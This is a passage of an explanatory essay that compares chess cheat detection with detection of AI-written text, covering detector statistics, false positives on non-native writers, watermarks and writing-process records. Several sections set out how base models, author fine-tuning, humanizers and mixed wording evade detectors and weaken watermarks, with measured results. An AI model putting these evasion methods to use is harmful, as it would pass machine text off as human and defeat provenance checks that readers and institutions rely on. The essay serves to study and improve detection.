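Saha and Ramdas developed a general version of this approach. Their test limits how much any single choice can count, and it remains valid if the true probabilities differ from the model's by up to a chosen tolerance, measured in total variation distance. They allow the same tolerance for the model of helped play. If the tolerance is at least half the distance between the two models, some behaviour fits both, and no useful test exists. With 5% help the distance is 0.045, so the tolerance must be below 0.0225. Once uncertainty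 about the baseline reaches that level, collecting more moves of the same kind does not make the test useful.

### Choices that depend on each other

Adding up log ratios also assumes that each choice is new evidence. If the first move of a plan determines the second, every decision effectively appears twice. The detector then counts the same evidence twice and reports a ratio of 5,000 to 1 when it should be about 71 to 1.

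A model that takes account of earlier moves can correct this. Once the player has made the first move of the plan, the model gives the second a probability close to 1, so the second adds almost nothing to the score. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009) prove in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* that the square-root law also holds when each element of the data depends on the one before. Chakraborty and colleagues found that detection takes more samples when texts are dependent, but is still possible.

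These results cover dependence that fades or stays within groups. A player's knowledge of an opening creates dependence that does neither, because it affects every game in which the opening appears. It therefore acts as a lasting error in the baseline, and the fiftieth such game adds little information to the first ten.

### When the rating already includes the help

The 1100-rated player who copies moves from a model of 1500-rated players stands out only until their own rating reaches about 1500. After that, if the model is accurate, there is no divergence between their moves and those of real 1500-rated players. If they have copied the model since their first game, they also have no earlier style to compare with, and further games played the same way will produce no evidence. Evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as supervised games.

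Part of the same problem arises with anyone whose results improve because of help. The disguised player above gains about 110 rating points, and the player's rating will reflect much of that gain before the 77 games are over. Suppose players rated 1600 split 62%, 26% and 12% between the three moves. The disguised player's split of 64%, 24% and 12% is so close to this that reaching 5,000-to-1 evidence would take about 6,000 choices instead of 770.

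There is some evidence that disguised help would look like ordinary improvement. When Jacob and colleagues combined Maia with a search that stayed close to its predictions, it predicted players' moves more accurately, and the gain was larger for players rated above the level Maia had learned from than for players at that level. They suggest that people's play changes as they improve much as it would if a little search were added. A detector that kept using the old 1500 baseline would also flag honest players who had improved.

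### A better private model

A site may have private data that lets it train a more accurate model of human play than the public ones a cheat can use. It can then test directly whether a player's moves fit a public model better than they fit its own.

Suppose the public model is the overconfident one from earlier, which gives 80%, 15% and 5% where the true split is 60%, 30% and 10%. A player who copies this model looks normal when compared with it. But measured against the true probabilities, the copy produces 0.092 nats of evidence per choice and reaches 5,000 to 1 after about 93 choices. A copy of a more accurate public model, which gives 62%, 29% and 9%, would take about 8,400 choices to reach the same odds. The cheat gains nothing from the model's errors, and they expose the copy even if the account's rating has matched its play from the start.

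In steganography, the outcome similarly depends on who knows more about innocent data. The square-root law applies if the detector knows the source exactly and the hider does not, as Ker explains in *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010). Ker also proves a parallel law for detectors whose knowledge is imperfect too.

*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) measures how much extra information helps a detector find hidden radio signals. The detector uses all the information available to it about the public signal to make the best prediction it can, subtracts that prediction, and tests the remainder. The amount a sender can hide is proportional to the variance of this remainder, so better prediction leaves less room to hide. The result requires that the detector is given the variance,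 and does not cover lasting uncertainty about it.

Marcus's comparison of chess models allows a rough estimate of the advantage. Allie 2.0 gives honest people's moves, on average, nine times the probability that Chessbook-1 does per 100 moves. At that rate, honest play would favour Allie 2.0 by 5,000 to 1 after about 400 moves, or ten games of 40 moves. The moves of someone copying Chessbook-1 would on average favour Chessbook-1. So a fairly small lead in prediction might be enough to expose copying within a dozen games. But the estimate uses an average over many players, and a test would have to allow for honest people whose play Chessbook-1 predicts better than Allie 2.0 does.

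## What AI-text detectors compare a text with

A chess detector measures how far a player's moves differ from what people would play. Most AI-text detectors instead measure how close a text comes to what a language model would write. A closer match counts as evidence of AI use, so unusual writing works in the writer's favour.

Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, so their probabilities are a rough imitation model of human writing. These probabilities can still help detect machine-written text, because programs that generate text usually favour likely words more than people do. Many detectors rely on a text fitting the model too well, just as a player who chose A every time in the 60/30/10 chess position fitted the model better than an honest player could.

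### Measuring how predictable a text is

As *DetectGPT* (2023) describes it, the most common detector before 2023 that needed no training examples averaged the log-probability of each word (or piece of a word) in a text under a language model. It flagged the text if the average was above a threshold.

A passage's average log-probability cannot show whether the writer or the subject is predictable, since a recipe contains the expected words whoever writes it. *DetectGPT* therefore compares each passage with slightly altered copies of itself. One model makes the changes, and another computes the log-probability of the original and of each copy. If a machine wrote the passage, most changes make it less probable, because its words were already close to the most likely ones. For a human passage, the average difference is near zero. On news articles, the method's AUROC was more than 0.1 higher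 than the best earlier method's for several models.

*Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) made the comparison cheaper by considering one word at a time. At each point, the language model gives probabilities for every word that could come next. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), the word after "President" is "Joe" with a probability of 37%, "Biden" with 24% and "Donald" with 11%. From these lists, the program works out the total log-probability μ that the passage would have on average if the model had drawn each word at random, and the standard deviation σ. The score is

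d = (log p(text) − μ) / σ.

This is a z-score, like Regan's for chess. Suppose the model gives three possible words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at each of 100 points in a text. If the words are drawn at random with those probabilities, their natural log probabilities add up to −89.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 5.6. A writer who picks the most likely word 75 times, the second most likely 20 times and the least likely 5 times gets a total of −73.9, which gives d = 2.8. A writer who picks them 55, 30 and 15 times gets d = −1.6.

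*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) uses two language models. It divides the text's log-perplexity, which is how surprising the first model finds the words on average, by the cross-perplexity, which is how surprising the first model finds the words the second model predicts. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so the ratio stays roughly the same.

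### Learning the machine's style

All these scores depend on which model supplies the probabilities. *Imitate Before Detect* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that Fast-DetectGPT did badly on human-written text that a language model had revised. On rewritten news articles its AUROC averaged 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. One reason is that much of the human author's content survives the revision. Another is that GPT-4 and similar models overuse words such as "delve" and "commendable". An older, general-purpose model rates these words as unlikely, so they made the revised text look more human to the detector.

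Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 polish 500 human passages from before 2019, then trained an older open model to prefer each polished version to the original. Because both versions had the same content, the model mostly learned the difference in style. Using this model to compute the same kind of score as Fast-DetectGPT raised AUROC on the rewritten articles from 0.45 to 0.87. On text polished by GPT-4o, AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.89, although all the training pairs came from GPT-3.5.

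Developers of most commercial detectors train a network on large numbers of texts labelled as human or machine until its score separates the two. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three commercial detectors in 2026, describes Pangram and Originality.ai as classifiers of this kind. Pangram's developers report that they repeatedly look for human texts that are difficult to classify and train the classifier on those. According to Epoch AI, GPTZero relies on perplexity and on "burstiness", or how much perplexity varies across a text.

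A trained classifier compares a text with both AI writing and whatever human writing its developers happened to collect. Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Texts Are Outliers* that human writing is too varied for any such collection to represent it. They prove that a classifier can be nearly optimal on its training texts and still do far worse on human writing that those texts do not cover.

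One of their own detectors turns each text into a point in a space with many dimensions. Training pulls machine texts towards a common centre, and the detector classifies any new text far from that centre as human. On a collection with text from 27 language models, its AUROC was 0.983, compared with 0.890 for an ordinary classifier tested alongside it. The paper's comparisons with other groups' detectors are harder to trust, because it gives Binoculars an AUROC of 0.617 in a table and 0.881 in the text, apparently for the same data.

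Zeng and colleagues use machine writing as the reference, as Chen and colleagues do. Both methods also use human texts in training. Chen and colleagues need them for one half of each pair, and Zeng and colleagues add a training step that pushes human and machine texts apart. The outlier design should protect eccentric writers, because a text can differ from machine writing in any way and still count as human. It doesn't protect people whose ordinary prose resembles typical machine writing.

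### Why human writing is a difficult baseline

Even a score that measures only how closely a text resembles machine writing needs human texts to set its threshold. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) uses a common method. It scores a set of human-written abstracts and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores, so that the detector flags 1% of them. The false-positive rate will be 1% for other writers only if their writing gets similar scores.

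Writers have no ratings that a detector could use to choose a comparison group. A school could group students by age or grades, but it would need a large collection of unaided writing from each group to know what to expect.

How often detectors mistake human writing for AI text also depends on genre. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Dalalah and Dalalah in which detectors were especially likely to flag literature reviews by mistake, presumably because the style is formulaic. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran detectors on 5.1 million web pages. An open version of Pangram produced fewer false positives than Binoculars on government and university sites, but more on .com sites. The researchers therefore estimated false positives separately for each detector by language, type of site, length of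 text and how central the site was in the web's network of links. Someone judging a single essay rarely has the data to make such estimates.

### Writers the baseline left out

The best-known failure involved people writing in a second language. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors classified almost all the American essays correctly but flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written.

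The essays that all seven detectors flagged had unusually low perplexity. Writers with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words, and many early detectors treated predictability as a sign of machine writing. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts that the false-positive rate fell to 11.6% when the researchers had ChatGPT improve the word choices in the TOEFL essays.

Checking the essays with a second detector would not have helped these writers much. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), reports that at least one of the seven detectors flagged 89 of the 91 essays, and that all seven flagged the same 18. If the detectors' mistakes had been independent, all seven should have flagged about three essays at most.

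The two groups of essays differed in more than the writers' first language. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum, and their writers were probably older than the eighth-graders who wrote the other essays and answering different questions. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) avoided this problem by comparing academic manuscripts by non-native speakers before and after a native speaker edited them. They had 135,389 pairs from an editing company that employs one of the researchers, and measured false positives on the pairs from before ChatGPT.

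Binoculars flagged 0.0% of the unedited manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and a method based on how highly a model ranks each word flagged 100%. The last result may be little evidence about the method itself, because a detector that flags everything probably has a threshold meant for some other kind of text. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate by five or six percentage points and lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, by at least nine. More fluent English does not reliably make a text look more human or more like a machine's. Park and colleagues tested only freely available detectors and had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison.

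Commercial detectors did much better on essays from applicants to an American master's programme, collected for *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026). Each applicant submitted at least five essays. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of the people who applied before they could have used ChatGPT, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. The researchers found no sign of a higher rate among international applicants or people who had taken an English test.

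The researchers could still have missed a small difference between groups. If applications were spread evenly over the six years of data, GPTZero's 0.8% comes to about 30 people, too few for a precise comparison. Applicants to a competitive master's programme also probably write better English than many language learners. In addition, the low rates apply to a strict setting. For GPTZero, which gave the researchers free access, they counted only essays that it labelled "AI written" with high confidence. Including lower-confidence and "mixed" labels raised the false-positive rate per essay about tenfold.

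*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) similarly reports that carefully developed detectors are not necessarily biased against non-native writers. The 61% figure from 2023 is therefore a poor guide to the leading commercial detectors, although some free ones still do very badly.

The baseline also leaves out other groups. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested widely downloaded detectors on Kazakh, and one of them flagged 81.4% of human passages and tended to give human texts higher scores than machine texts. If 5% of the essays at a Kazakh school came from a machine and this detector caught every one, only about 6% of the students it flagged would have used AI. Detectors calibrated on human Kazakh text kept false-positive rates near 1% but missed much of the machine text.

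### How often detectors are wrong

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, an older open one. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including novels, news articles, blog posts, reviews and résumés. Average length ranged from about 80 words for Amazon reviews to 970 for novels. For each passage, four language models then wrote a version of similar length and content. These are the results when every detector used the same threshold, a score of 0.5 out of 1:

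| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa missed few AI passages only because it flagged almost everything. Originality.ai's results depend heavily on the threshold. When Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each genre, Originality.ai missed at most 4.5% of AI passages for any genre and language model. However, they chose those thresholds using the test passages, which no school or publisher would be able to do.

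Short AI-written texts were harder to detect. Among passages of under 50 words by Claude Opus 4, GPTZero missed 10% of blog posts, 12% of Amazon reviews and 17% of restaurant reviews. Pangram missed at most 1.5% of each type. Originality.ai did not score some of the short texts, so the researchers left it out of this test.

In 2026, Epoch AI tested newer versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages of about 500 words. The human-written set had 495 passages from before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Each detector also judged 297 passages that three recent language models had written from short, simple instructions. Pangram flagged all of them, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two.

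Originality.ai missed many AI texts in a 2025 test but flagged few human ones. In a 2026 test, it missed almost no AI texts but flagged 4% of the human ones. The difference could be due to the tests using different texts, or to a change in how the company balances the two kinds of error.

The best commercial detectors therefore usually catch unaltered AI text of a few hundred words easily. Their exact false-positive rates are less certain. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* puts the company's own rate on academic essays at 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, and cites the 0.51% that its competitor Turnitin reports. If a university received 100,000 papers a year, all written by students unaided, those rates would mean 4 and 510 false accusations. A detector that makes no errors on 1,992 passages could still have a true rate as high as about 1 in 660. Confirming a rate of 1 in 25,000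 would take roughly 75,000 human texts without a mistake.

As in chess, a flag is more likely to be correct where outside help is common. In the latest year that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. If its false-positive rate was still 0.8%, fewer than 2% of the flagged applicants had not used AI. At the same rate, in a class where 1% of students used AI, almost half of the flagged students would not have used it, even if the detector flagged every student who did.

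Requiring two detectors to agree can reduce false accusations, but only if they make different mistakes. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives from the open version of Pangram and from Binoculars were almost independent. Two independent detectors that each flag 1% of human texts would both flag only 1 in 10,000. The researchers did not treat the commercial version of Pangram as a second opinion on the open one because their errors were too closely related.

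Text that a person wrote and an AI lightly edited is a harder case. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% of lightly edited abstracts when the originals dated from 2013–15 and 80% when they dated from 2023–25. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Whether these flags are mistakes depends on the rules. If a journal allows AI to correct an author's English, a detector that responds to machine style will flag authors who followed the rules.

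### Comparing writers with their own earlier work

Detectors could avoid some of these problems by comparing a text with the same person's earlier writing, just as a personal chess baseline compares a player's moves with their earlier games. A student who has always used simple, predictable words would not look suspicious for using them again.

The method is older than language models. In the early 1960s, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used it to study twelve of the *Federalist Papers* (1787–88) whose authorship historians disputed. Alexander Hamilton used the word "upon" about three times per thousand words, while James Madison hardly ever used it. It was also rare in the disputed papers, which, together with the frequencies of many other common words, pointed to Madison.

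Such a comparison is much weaker when the text is short. In 2,000 words, Hamilton would use "upon" about six times on average. If each use were independent, he would leave it out of about one in 400 texts of that length, but out of more than a fifth of 500-word essays. A detector has to combine many habits like this one, and it needs enough earlier writing to measure each of them. The researchers who identified chess players had 100 games from each player, while a teacher may have five essays from a student, all on different subjects.

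A mismatch also does not prove that a machine wrote the text. *Who Wrote This?* distinguishes between classifying a text as machine-like, working out what process produced it, and certifying that a particular person wrote it under particular conditions. A student's style may change because of a tutor, a friend or a term of hard work. Human editors typically made about 200 changes to each of the manuscripts that Park and colleagues sampled.

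As in chess, the earlier work must also be the person's own, so essays written under supervision are better for comparison. But people write differently in a timed exam than over several weeks at home.

Samples of a person's writing can also help a language model imitate that person. Epoch AI gave models five passages by each author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The three detectors tested had no access to the author's other work, and they missed 10% to 18% of these imitations.

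## Language models trained to write like people

Epoch AI tested imitations written by AI assistants, which write less like people than the base models they are built from. A base model is trained only to predict text, so it continues whatever it is given, much as Maia continues a chess game. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. This training also gives the model recognisable habits, such as overuse of certain words and tidy formatting, which detectors use to identify AI text. Training the model on human writing again can weaken these habits and make its text harder to detect.

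### How human a base model looks

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, measured how much the second stage of training affects detector scores. They took the first sentence of each of 256 human-written passages, had small open models continue it, and scored only the continuations. GPTZero's average probability of a human author was 96.7% for the base version of Llama-3-8B and 30.3% for the assistant version. Pangram's averages were 98.8% and 17.1%. Training the assistant version further on ordinary web pages restored much of its resemblance to human writing, although that training did not use a detector.

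Xu and colleagues conclude that current detectors mostly respond to traces of assistant training. According to *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026), Pangram partly accepts this, since its technical report places base-model text outside the detector's scope. Dhingra and Pruthi tested base models from four families against the newer Pangram 4, and most of the continuations still passed as human.

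But text from base models does not always look human. When Dhingra and Pruthi gave a base model whole tasks to complete, with two worked examples, Pangram's average AI score was 11% for short stories, 60% for tasks with exact instructions and 85% for health questions. The examples for the instruction tasks came from Claude, Anthropic's assistant, which may explain the 60% score. The 85% score is harder to explain because the health examples came from physicians.

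The base model also did the tasks poorly. Its stories scored 7% for coherence, compared with 100% for Claude's, and its health answers scored 13%, compared with 70% for Claude's. Someone who wants usable text that looks human needs a model with some of the abilities that come from assistant training.

### Tuning a model on one author

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small, specific collection of text, can supply both. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared fine-tuned models with ordinary assistants and with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, following a description of what should happen.

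In the first part, three assistants of the time and the human writers imitated 50 authors, after seeing 20 sample passages by each. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model from 2024, separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing which came from a machine. They chose the AI passage this often:

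| Readers and question | Ordinary assistants | Models tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

The first column converts the paper's odds ratios into percentages, because the ratios make the preferences look larger than they are. The paper reports the writers' 74%, for example, as an odds ratio of 8.16, because it divides the odds of choosing the AI passage (about 2.9 to 1) by the odds of choosing the human one (about 1 to 2.9).

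Pangram flagged 97% of the ordinary assistants' passages and GPTZero flagged 91%. For the tuned models' passages, Pangram flagged 3% and GPTZero flagged none. Neither detector flagged any human passages at the strict threshold the researchers chose. There were only 30 tuned passages, one per author, so Pangram's 3% is a single passage. Its true rate could be as high as 17%, but the fall from 97% is still far too large to be chance.

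Giving ordinary assistants samples of an author's work was not enough to hide their writing from detectors. Asking for human-sounding prose doesn't help much either. When Dhingra and Pruthi told Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, the average AI score Pangram gave its prose rose from 77% to 82%.

### Shifting style towards human text in general

In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models to write like people in general, rather than like a particular author. They used human-written news articles and scientific abstracts as the preferred examples and the models' own versions as the rejected ones, then tested several detectors on the new output.

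For news articles by one of the models, Llama 3.1, they set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of human articles. Two versions of the training lowered the share of machine articles that MAGE caught from 99.7% to between 6% and 18%. The share caught by LLM-DetectAIve, another trained classifier, fell from 43% to between 1% and 4%. RADAR still caught the most, between 57% and 76%, down from 99.5%. Its developers had trained it against a program that paraphrased machine text to fool it, which may have prepared it for this kind of change.

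After one round of the simpler training, average performance across all the detectors fell by about 35 percentage points on Llama's news articles, but by only about 5 points on abstracts. Some detectors were already doing badly on abstracts, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

The training also left most of the measurable difference between human and machine writing. Pedrotti and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well many features of grammar and sentence structure separate two groups of texts. The score for human and machine news articles was 0.763 before the training, and afterwards it was 0.764 in one version and 0.714 in the other. The training had removed the particular clues the detectors relied on, but a detector that used other clues, or was trained on the new output, might still have worked.

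### What the disguise costs

Commercial tools known as humanizers take the simpler approach of rewriting finished AI text until detectors no longer flag it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, most of Pangram's high scores for AI-written academic text disappeared after humanizing. But each rewrite can change the text's meaning.

One example in Xu and colleagues' paper shows how easy such changes are to miss. An AI-written news story mentioned that people had criticised London's Metropolitan Police in 2016 over photographs of knife-crime victims. After repeated rewriting, GPTZero and Pangram both rated the story 100% human, but it now dated the criticism to November 2018. A language model still gave the rewrite nine out of ten for keeping the original meaning.

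In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) looked for such changes by running a fact-checking program on the output of 11 commercial humanizers. Every tool changed or dropped a number, date, name or quoted phrase in at least 35% of the documents that contained one, and the worst did so in 65%. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wordings, so rewording them does little harm. Without quoted phrases, the range was 11% to 58%.

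An open humanizer did better on American government texts, keeping at least 97% of numbers and names. But it reworded at least two-thirds of the quotations, most of which were statements by named people, even though it was instructed to leave quotations unchanged. A reader would have no reason to suspect that the person quoted never said those words.

A tool can alter a document's details and still fail to evade detectors. Seven commercial detectors gave one tool's output an average 96% probability of being human-written, but gave another's only 13%, even though the second tool had altered details in 55% of the documents. Across the 11 tools, those that evaded detectors better tended to preserve less of the original text, but Wang and colleagues tested too few tools to rule out chance.

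Dhingra and Pruthi found a way to avoid much of the damage. Claude Opus 5 directed the writing, but most of the final wording came from a base model or from material the user had supplied. Their table of results gives these figures for Claude working normally and with most of the wording borrowed:

| Task | Quality score | Pangram's AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 100% → 89% | 100% → 6% |
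| Answers based on a document | 82% → 88% | 13% → 3% |
| Tasks with exact instructions | 96% → 94% | 97% → 23% |
| Health questions | 70% → 62% | 100% → 66% |

Pangram's scores for the document answers were low from the start because many of the words came from the documents. On the health questions, Claude was told to put accuracy first. It borrowed less wording in those answers, and Pangram flagged much more of the text as AI-written.

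Rewriting Claude's finished answers did far more harm. The heaviest rewriting that Dhingra and Pruthi tried cut the share of document answers fully supported by the source from 82% to under 1%, and Pangram still gave the rewritten stories an AI score of 73%. But the borrowed wording raised the cost of one short story at list prices from about 6 cents to $1.70, not counting the computers needed to run the base model. That would be a large expense for someone producing thousands of texts, but it would hardly deter a student writing one essay.

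### Detectors trained on disguised text

Detector companies respond by collecting disguised text and training their detectors on it. Pangram reports that version 3.2 caught four times as many humanized texts as version 3.1 in the company's own tests. That could mean a rise from 20% to 80% or from 2% to 8%, so a school cannot use the figure to estimate how many texts would still go undetected. Pangram (2026) also lists better detection of humanized text among the changes in version 3.3, released in May. Dhingra and Pruthi's results from September show that a newer version still missed a good deal of disguised text.

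Humanized AI text is hard to detect partly because a detector that catches more of it also wrongly flags more human writers. Pangram says that several of its internal models catch humanized text almost perfectly, but that it does not release them because they flag too many human writers.

Wang and colleagues ran into the same problem with a different kind of detector. They took 92 passages by American government agencies, had language models rewrite them in stereotypical AI prose, and then used the open humanizer to disguise the results. Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between stated options, judged whether a person or an AI had written each text. It distinguished the human originals from the disguised versions with an AUROC of 0.86, while Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT, RADAR and an older classifier scored between 0.65 and 0.69. The researchers did not test Pangram or GPTZero on these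 texts.

At a threshold of 50% probability, Jev labeled 24% of the human originals as AI. At a stricter threshold, it flagged 5% of the human originals and 57% of the disguised texts. If one text in ten were disguised, only about 56% of the texts flagged at the stricter threshold would be disguised ones.

General-purpose models may still become useful detectors, because they can judge a text's ideas as well as its wording. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) had such models judge separately whether a document's ideas and its prose came from a person. Their accuracy correlated with their general ability at 0.94. Judging the ideas might still work when a disguise changes only the wording. It would help less with a text whose ideas came from the person who signed it.

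### A style that outlasts the disguise

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, found that text from models trained to fool one detector can still be easy to detect with another. Their detector used a network trained to recognise individual people's writing, whatever the topic. It measured how close a new text was in style to 100 samples from the original, undisguised model.

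Training three open models to evade Fast-DetectGPT on Reddit comments lowered that detector's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35, so it now tended to rate machine comments as more human than real ones. The style detector's AUROC fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, and it was still 0.96 when the researchers trained the models to evade the style detector itself. A control that used the same 100 samples but compared meaning instead of style reached at most 0.66, so the samples alone do not explain the result.

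Rivera Soto and colleagues think the fingerprint survives because there is no single human style for a model to move towards. Training a model to write less like a machine removes some of its old habits without making it write like any particular person.

They then built a rewriting program that imitated specific writers, using a few samples from each. Its training also rewarded text that a detector classified as human. On single texts, it evaded all nine detectors they tried, including those based on style.

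The disguise failed when a detector averaged its scores over several texts from the same source, as expected from the statistical argument of Chakraborty and colleagues. Five blog posts were enough, but the program had been trained only on text from Reddit, and blogs were less like that text. On Reddit, the disguise worked until the detector averaged about 50 comments. The comments had an average length of 58 words or word pieces, so 50 contain about as much text as one long essay.

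The researchers therefore recommend judging a person's writing as a whole instead of one document at a time. They point out that schools, journals and online platforms often already hold many texts by the same person. The approach works less well when a student disguises a single essay, because averaging it with their honest essays would make it harder to detect.

### Why resemblance costs less than in chess

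A chess program that imitates people has to play less like them to become stronger. Writing does not seem to have the same trade-off, because the author-tuned models became both harder to detect and more popular with readers.

One reason is that a chess cheat starts from human play, while an AI assistant starts with habits that people do not share, some of which readers dislike. Removing clichés, for example, made the text better as well as more human. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and the expert readers' preferences in the ordinary assistants' passages, but almost none of it in the tuned models' passages.

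Another reason is that people can have a model imitate an excellent writer instead of an average one. A chess player's rating shows how well they are expected to play, but a detector that checks only whether a person wrote a text will accept a prize-winning novelist's style from anyone. This no longer works when the baseline is one particular person. If a student's essays suddenly read like Margaret Atwood's, they look human but don't match the student's earlier work. Imitating the student's own style would avoid this, but if the essay also stayed at the student's usual quality, the student would gain little beyond saved time.

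Making a model write more like people can reduce its accuracy, much as making a chess model play more like people can reduce its strength. Health answers lost quality as more of the wording came from a base model, and the rewriting tools changed facts. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked for short literary passages based on a supplied outline, so their readers had no facts to check and no long argument to follow.

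### Writing in one's own voice

The same training has honest uses. A person could tune a model on their own letters and have it draft new ones, or use it to correct their English while keeping their usual style. Neither use deceives anyone who knows about it or has no reason to care. A letter drafted this way is deceptive if the recipient believes the writer chose every word and would feel differently on learning otherwise. This is close to the question about email that *Mimetic Models* left open. For exams and journals, a rule settles the matter.

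Even if a publisher labels a book as AI-written, the book could still take sales from the author whose style it copies. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text at $81 per author, compared with $25,000 for one of their human writers. They argue that training a model on an author's complete works to imitate them should not count as fair use under American copyright law. Labels might reduce the harm if readers care who wrote a book, but the experiment cannot show how much they care because its readers did not know who wrote the text.

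Some of the writers thought that a text's origin mattered a great deal. *Can Good Writing Be Generative? (2026)*, a study with a similar design, interviewed professionally trained writers who had discovered that they preferred AI passages. Many responded that the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it. If they are right, even a perfect imitation of a text lacks something readers want, and readers can only tell whether a text has it from evidence of how it was written.

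### Watermarks

A watermark provides evidence that a language model wrote a text, and it doesn't rely on style. A language model uses random numbers to choose between words that would do equally well. A watermark replaces them with numbers that look random but come from a secret key. Anyone with the key can later check whether the word choices match those numbers.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude's version calculates these numbers from the key and the few preceding words. Each word remains as likely as it would be without the watermark, so readers cannot notice a difference. Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, which has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2. Around 190 organisations have signed the accompanying code of practice.

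An older method makes it easier to calculate how much text a watermark needs. At each word, the key selects a random quarter of the vocabulary, and the model leans slightly towards it. If G of a text's N words fall in the selected quarter, the z-score is

z = (G − 0.25N) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × N).

Suppose, for illustration, that the lean raises the share of selected words from 25% to 50%. To flag only one unmarked text in 100,000, a detector needs a z-score threshold of about 4.3. A fully marked text reaches this on average after about 55 words. If only half the words carry the mark, it takes about 220 words, and if only a tenth do, about 5,500. Halving the share of marked words quadruples the text required, as the square-root law suggests.

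Mixed text is therefore a serious weakness. Dhingra and Pruthi estimated how well a watermark of this older kind could be detected when most of the wording came from an unmarked base model. At the same false-positive rate, detection of the short stories fell from essentially 100% to under 1%. For health answers, which were longer and contained more of Claude's own words, it fell to 40%. They simulated these results because Anthropic uses a different method and had no public detector to test.

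Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes the mark. The mark is also weak in short passages, and in computer code and factual statements, where often only one word is correct.

A watermark can also mislead people about honest writers. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a text may carry the mark even if Claude only proofread or translated it. Anthropic expects light proofreading to add too few new words for the mark to be detected, but every word of a translation comes from Claude. If a student wrote an essay in Kazakh and had Claude translate it, the whole translation would be marked, and the detector could not distinguish it from an essay Claude had written from scratch.

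The absence of a watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Each company's key can be used to detect only that company's text, and people can run open models that have no watermark. Access to the detector is also limited. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes it as a private preview for eligible organisations, including regulators, news media, researchers and educational organisations.

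### Records of the writing process

A watermark can help show that a machine was involved, but an honest writer needs evidence that they did the work themselves. A record of the writing process can provide some. Pangram offers a tool for Google Docs that replays how a document was written and shows whether much of it was pasted in. If the record shows paragraphs growing, moving and disappearing over several days, the text is unlikely to have come finished from a chatbot.

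People may paste text for innocent reasons, such as moving paragraphs from their own notes or writing in another program. Typing text doesn't prove that someone wrote it, because they could be copying an AI's essay from another screen. Copying would probably produce unusually steady typing with few revisions, just as the chess account moved every ten seconds. But chess models have learned to imitate human thinking times, and a program might learn to imitate drafting.

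Schools could get stronger evidence by supervising some of the writing or asking students to explain their choices afterwards, but both take staff time. Recording every keystroke intrudes on privacy, and a school that relies on these records has to decide how to treat honest students who don't have them, perhaps because they dictated the essay or wrote the first draft on paper.

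## How well language models imitate less able people

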